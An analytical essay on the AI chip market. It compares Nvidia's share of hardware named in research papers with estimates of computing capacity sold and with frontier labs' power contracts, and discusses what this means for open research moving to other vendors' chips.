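Air Street publishes the paper counts partly because it thinks they show where the industry is heading. In its notes to the 2026 edition, Air Street Press calls early adopters' use of chips in research papers "a leading indicator of broader industry usage". It also says that the counts do not fully measure the hardware that closed labs use or that people use through an API.

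The claim that paper counts predict hardware concentration assumes that researchers adopt new chips before companies do, that companies end up buying what researchers used, and that papers report their hardware accurately. The first assumption is false for Nvidia's expensive chips, and the evidence for the other two is mixed.

### Testing the leading-indicator claim

The H100 is a good test because it was the most important new AI chip of the period. By Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia sold about 890,000 H100s in 2023, when only 160 papers named the chip. Sales of the H100 and H200 peaked in the third quarter of 2024. By the end of that year, Nvidia had made more than four fifths of its sales of the two chips through October 2025, but they had only about 2,200 mentions, less than a quarter of the 2026 projection. Someone relying on the paper counts would have noticed the Hopper boom about two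 years late. Publication delays explain part of this lag, but the counts still fail as a leading indicator because they weren't available early enough to predict the boom.

Air Street's claim fits the startups better. Cerebras and Groq, the two with the most mentions in 2024, later signed very large deals. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, and OpenAI signed up for 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems a month later. This evidence is weak, though. Graphcore had the most mentions of any startup in 2022 but was sold two years later, and because most of these papers had company authors, a high count may only mean that a startup could afford a research team.

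Industry could plausibly follow research, because graduates take their CUDA skills into their first jobs and companies build on code that researchers release. But Nvidia's share of mentions has stayed at about 90% or more since 2023, and we can't tell from a steady share which side is following the other. Changes among Nvidia's rivals are more informative, and they mostly count against Air Street's view. AMD sold the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s in 2024, when its chips had 264 mentions. Its mentions fell slightly in 2025, the year OpenAI agreed to take 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, and are projected to rise in 2026, after that deal.

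The evidence on Google's TPUs is harder to judge. If the jump in TPU mentions in 2024 was real, it came before the strongest growth in TPU sales, as Air Street would predict. But TPU capacity sold roughly tripled in 2025 while mentions drifted down.

Air Street's qualification about closed labs and APIs addresses much of the third premise. The 2026 edition describes papers as a leading indicator only for "some forms of adoption". This claim is more defensible than the original, but Air Street doesn't specify which forms it means, so it is hard to say what future sales figures would disprove it.

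### What popular open models disclose

Even developers who release their models often don't report what they trained them on. In the June 2026 audit, researchers at Hugging Face and the Centre for European Policy Studies examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of early May. Their software searched each model's description page and, where they existed, its code repository and paper for chip names and for software tied to one vendor. A strong signal such as CUDA could settle the classification on its own, while a language model judged weaker signals.

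Of the 3,876 models in the results, 1,581 (41%) showed signs of Nvidia hardware, and at least 40% showed no sign of any hardware. That leaves at most 19% with signs of other vendors only. Nvidia's share of the models with any sign of hardware is therefore at least 68%, and it would be 82% if half of all models showed no sign. Hugging Face gives an exact count in its text only for Nvidia, but it reports that Google and a few others account for most TPU use.

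The classification could be wrong in both directions. Description pages often include sample code that loads the model onto a "cuda" device, but this code is for running the model and doesn't show which hardware the developer trained it on. PyTorch even uses the name "cuda" for AMD cards. In the other direction, the audit accepts Apple's MLX software as a signal for Apple chips, though people often convert popular models to MLX after training to run them on a Mac. The 68% is best treated as a rough floor.

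In the audit, Zhipu AI was the only notable lab with documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips, but others reportedly use them without disclosing it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model entirely on Nvidia hardware. Reports suggest that it trained V4 on a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, but its model pages and technical reports don't mention Ascend. Some information about Ascend training appears only in Chinese-language announcements. DeepSeek also reportedly runs V4 for its users on the newer Ascend 950, while the Compute Index tracks the Ascend 910. Mentions of Huawei's chips, projected at 213 for 2026, could therefore grow slowly even if Chinese labs were adopting the chips quickly.

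### Computing capacity sold

"Concentration" can refer to what researchers name, to the computing capacity that chip companies have sold, or to what the leading labs have contracted to use. Nvidia's share is very different in each case:

| What is concentrated | Measure | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware named in research | Chip mentions, 2024 | 91% |
| Computing capacity sold | H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 | about 65% |
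| Capacity contracted by frontier labs | OpenAI's and Anthropic's deals with a disclosed size in gigawatts, October 2026 | about 27% |

The middle row comes from estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance also depends on memory, networking and software.

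Estimating how many chips each company has sold is harder. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the company's reported AI computing revenue, splits it between chip models using comments to investors, and divides by an estimated price. These estimates can be checked against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had sold 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch estimates 4.3 million and about 2.5 million.

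Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it makes, so Epoch estimates the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Epoch estimates how much of that revenue comes from Google and divides it by a price per chip based on manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. The Amazon figure relies mainly on one company statement, and the Huawei figure on analysts' estimates.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of these, or about 65%, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Adding up Epoch's quarterly estimates, with a later correction for Amazon, gives shares of about 18% for Google's TPUs, 7% for Amazon, 6% for AMD and 4% for Huawei.

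Nvidia's share in the same data was 100% in early 2022 because Epoch AI had no figures for other companies then, which exaggerates the later decline. Epoch AI's Google data start in late 2022 and its data on the other companies in 2024. From then until the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's share of each quarter's sales stayed between 61% and 65%. Since 2024, Nvidia's share has been fairly flat in both papers and sales, but the two levels are more than 25 percentage points apart.

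Counting only Nvidia and Google, Nvidia's share of capacity sold fell from 87% in the third quarter of 2023 to 75% two years later. This shift barely appears in the paper counts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter and about 2.5 times Epoch's estimate for a year earlier. But Epoch finds that sales of all AI chips have also been growing about 2.5 times a year, so Google's share of new capacity may have changed little since 2025.

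All these estimates are uncertain, and Epoch AI sometimes revises them a lot. In January 2026 it raised its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36%, and in March it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. But each change moved Nvidia's estimated share by only about three percentage points, so errors of this size can't explain the gap between 65% and 91%.

### Power under contract

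OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosed contracts favour other vendors. The State of AI Report charts only deals whose size is public in gigawatts of electrical power. As of 1 October 2026, they were:

| Chips | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10 GW | about 1.3 GW |
| OpenAI's own design, made with Broadcom | 10 GW | |
| Google TPU | | 5 GW |
| AMD | 6 GW | 2 GW |
| Amazon Trainium | about 2 GW | 5 GW |
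| Cerebras | 0.75 GW | |
| Nvidia's share | 35% | 10% |

Most of these figures are upper limits. OpenAI's Nvidia deal is a letter of intent, and its Broadcom deal is a term sheet that runs to 2029. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported in September that Broadcom had begun shipping OpenAI's first chips. Anthropic's AMD chips are due starting in the first half of 2027.

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so its listed contracts add up to about 15 times that. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's chips as predominantly Nvidia's, but thinks Trainium2 plausibly made up over half of Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic had already moved much of its computing away from Nvidia by then, while OpenAI's shift was still mostly planned.

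The case that OpenAI's contracts are mostly for non-Nvidia chips is also weaker than the table suggests. The State of AI Report leaves out an 8-gigawatt campus in Ohio because no source makes clear whether it is part of the Nvidia commitment. If the campus were extra Nvidia capacity, Nvidia would have 18 gigawatts against 18.75 for everyone else. The chart also omits deals disclosed only in dollars. The State of AI Report lists $250 billion of Microsoft Azure services for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic, and both deals presumably include a lot of Nvidia hardware.

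### Why the measures differ

A paper based on one gaming card adds as much to the index as a paper on a model trained on thousands of H100s. Epoch's figures give far more weight to the second and leave out gaming cards. But this doesn't explain much of the gap. Removing the RTX 4090 from the 2026 projection would lower Nvidia's share of mentions only from 91% to 89%. Even if half of Nvidia's mentions were of gaming cards, removing them would still leave Nvidia with 83%.

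Who buys the chips probably matters more. Nvidia sells to almost anyone, while Google's TPUs serve mostly Google and a few large customers. Epoch AI notes that, according to Google, about half of the company's machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business and the rest stays in-house. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, identified Anthropic as a customer for at least 1 million TPUs and Meta as another large customer. A million chips in one customer's data centres can serve a huge number of users but lead to very few open papers. Trainium is a more extreme case. It has about 7% of the capacity sold, including Amazon's older AI chips, but no line of its own in the index.

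Secrecy at the leading labs can explain only part of the difference, because those labs don't use most of the world's AI hardware. Epoch estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of operating capacity at the end of 2025, and that the total was probably still below half with the AI labs at Google and Meta included. Much of the rest runs advertising and recommendation systems, cloud services and smaller companies' models, and few of those uses lead to a paper that names a chip.

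The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration, shows the size of the difference. It is the sum of the squared market shares, so it equals 1 for a monopoly and 0.5 for two equal companies. For chip mentions in 2024, Nvidia alone contributes 0.91², or 0.828, and all the others add only about 0.002, giving about 0.83. For cumulative capacity at the end of 2025, the sum is:

0.65² + 0.18² + 0.07² + 0.06² + 0.04² = 0.465

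Dividing 1 by each result gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration, which is 1.2 for mentions and about 2.2 for capacity. Neither Air Street nor Epoch publishes this comparison, which is rough because it sets one year's mentions beside four years of sales and the two datasets cover different chips. Both original results are still well above 0.18, the level above which US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated.

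### What the counts show about open research

Weighting papers equally is an advantage when measuring how far open research depends on one vendor, because a university group's work matters there even if it runs on a single card. About nine in ten chip mentions are of Nvidia hardware, which runs on Nvidia's own software. If Nvidia raised its prices, ended support for an old card or lost the right to sell to some country, a large share of open research would be affected. Google's millions of TPUs would be little immediate help to groups whose code runs only on CUDA.

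The counts can't show how much of this dependence is due to software. Some groups use Nvidia chips because their code requires them, and others because their university bought A100s in 2021. The difference matters for policy, since better software for rival chips would help groups held back by their code, while groups limited by their university's hardware need access to different machines.

A researcher who wants to switch from Nvidia to AMD will find fewer people to learn from. The 2026 projection has about 95 Nvidia mentions for every AMD mention, so people have probably tested much less released code on AMD cards. The sensible first step is to list the operations the project needs and check whether each has a version tuned for the new chip.

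Matching earlier results is a subtler problem. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the answer. If a machine keeps four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001 after rounding. Different chips split up long sums differently, and the small discrepancies pass through many layers of a neural network.

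Hugging Face cites research that found differences of up to 9% in a model's accuracy, due partly to the hardware running it. It also cites a test in which the model GLM-4.6 scored from roughly 0% to 85% on the same science questions, depending on which company hosted it. A score near zero more likely reflects a faulty setup than a different chip, but someone who sees only the final score can't tell which caused it.

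Comparing a new method run on an AMD card or a TPU with a published result from an Nvidia card is therefore risky. A fair comparison requires running the older method on the new chip too, ideally with several random seeds to see how much scores vary on the same chip. These extra runs take time and compute, so a group should plan for them before committing to new hardware. Keeping access to one Nvidia card during the move would also help, because the group could run the same code on both machines to check whether a poor result comes from the method or from the port.
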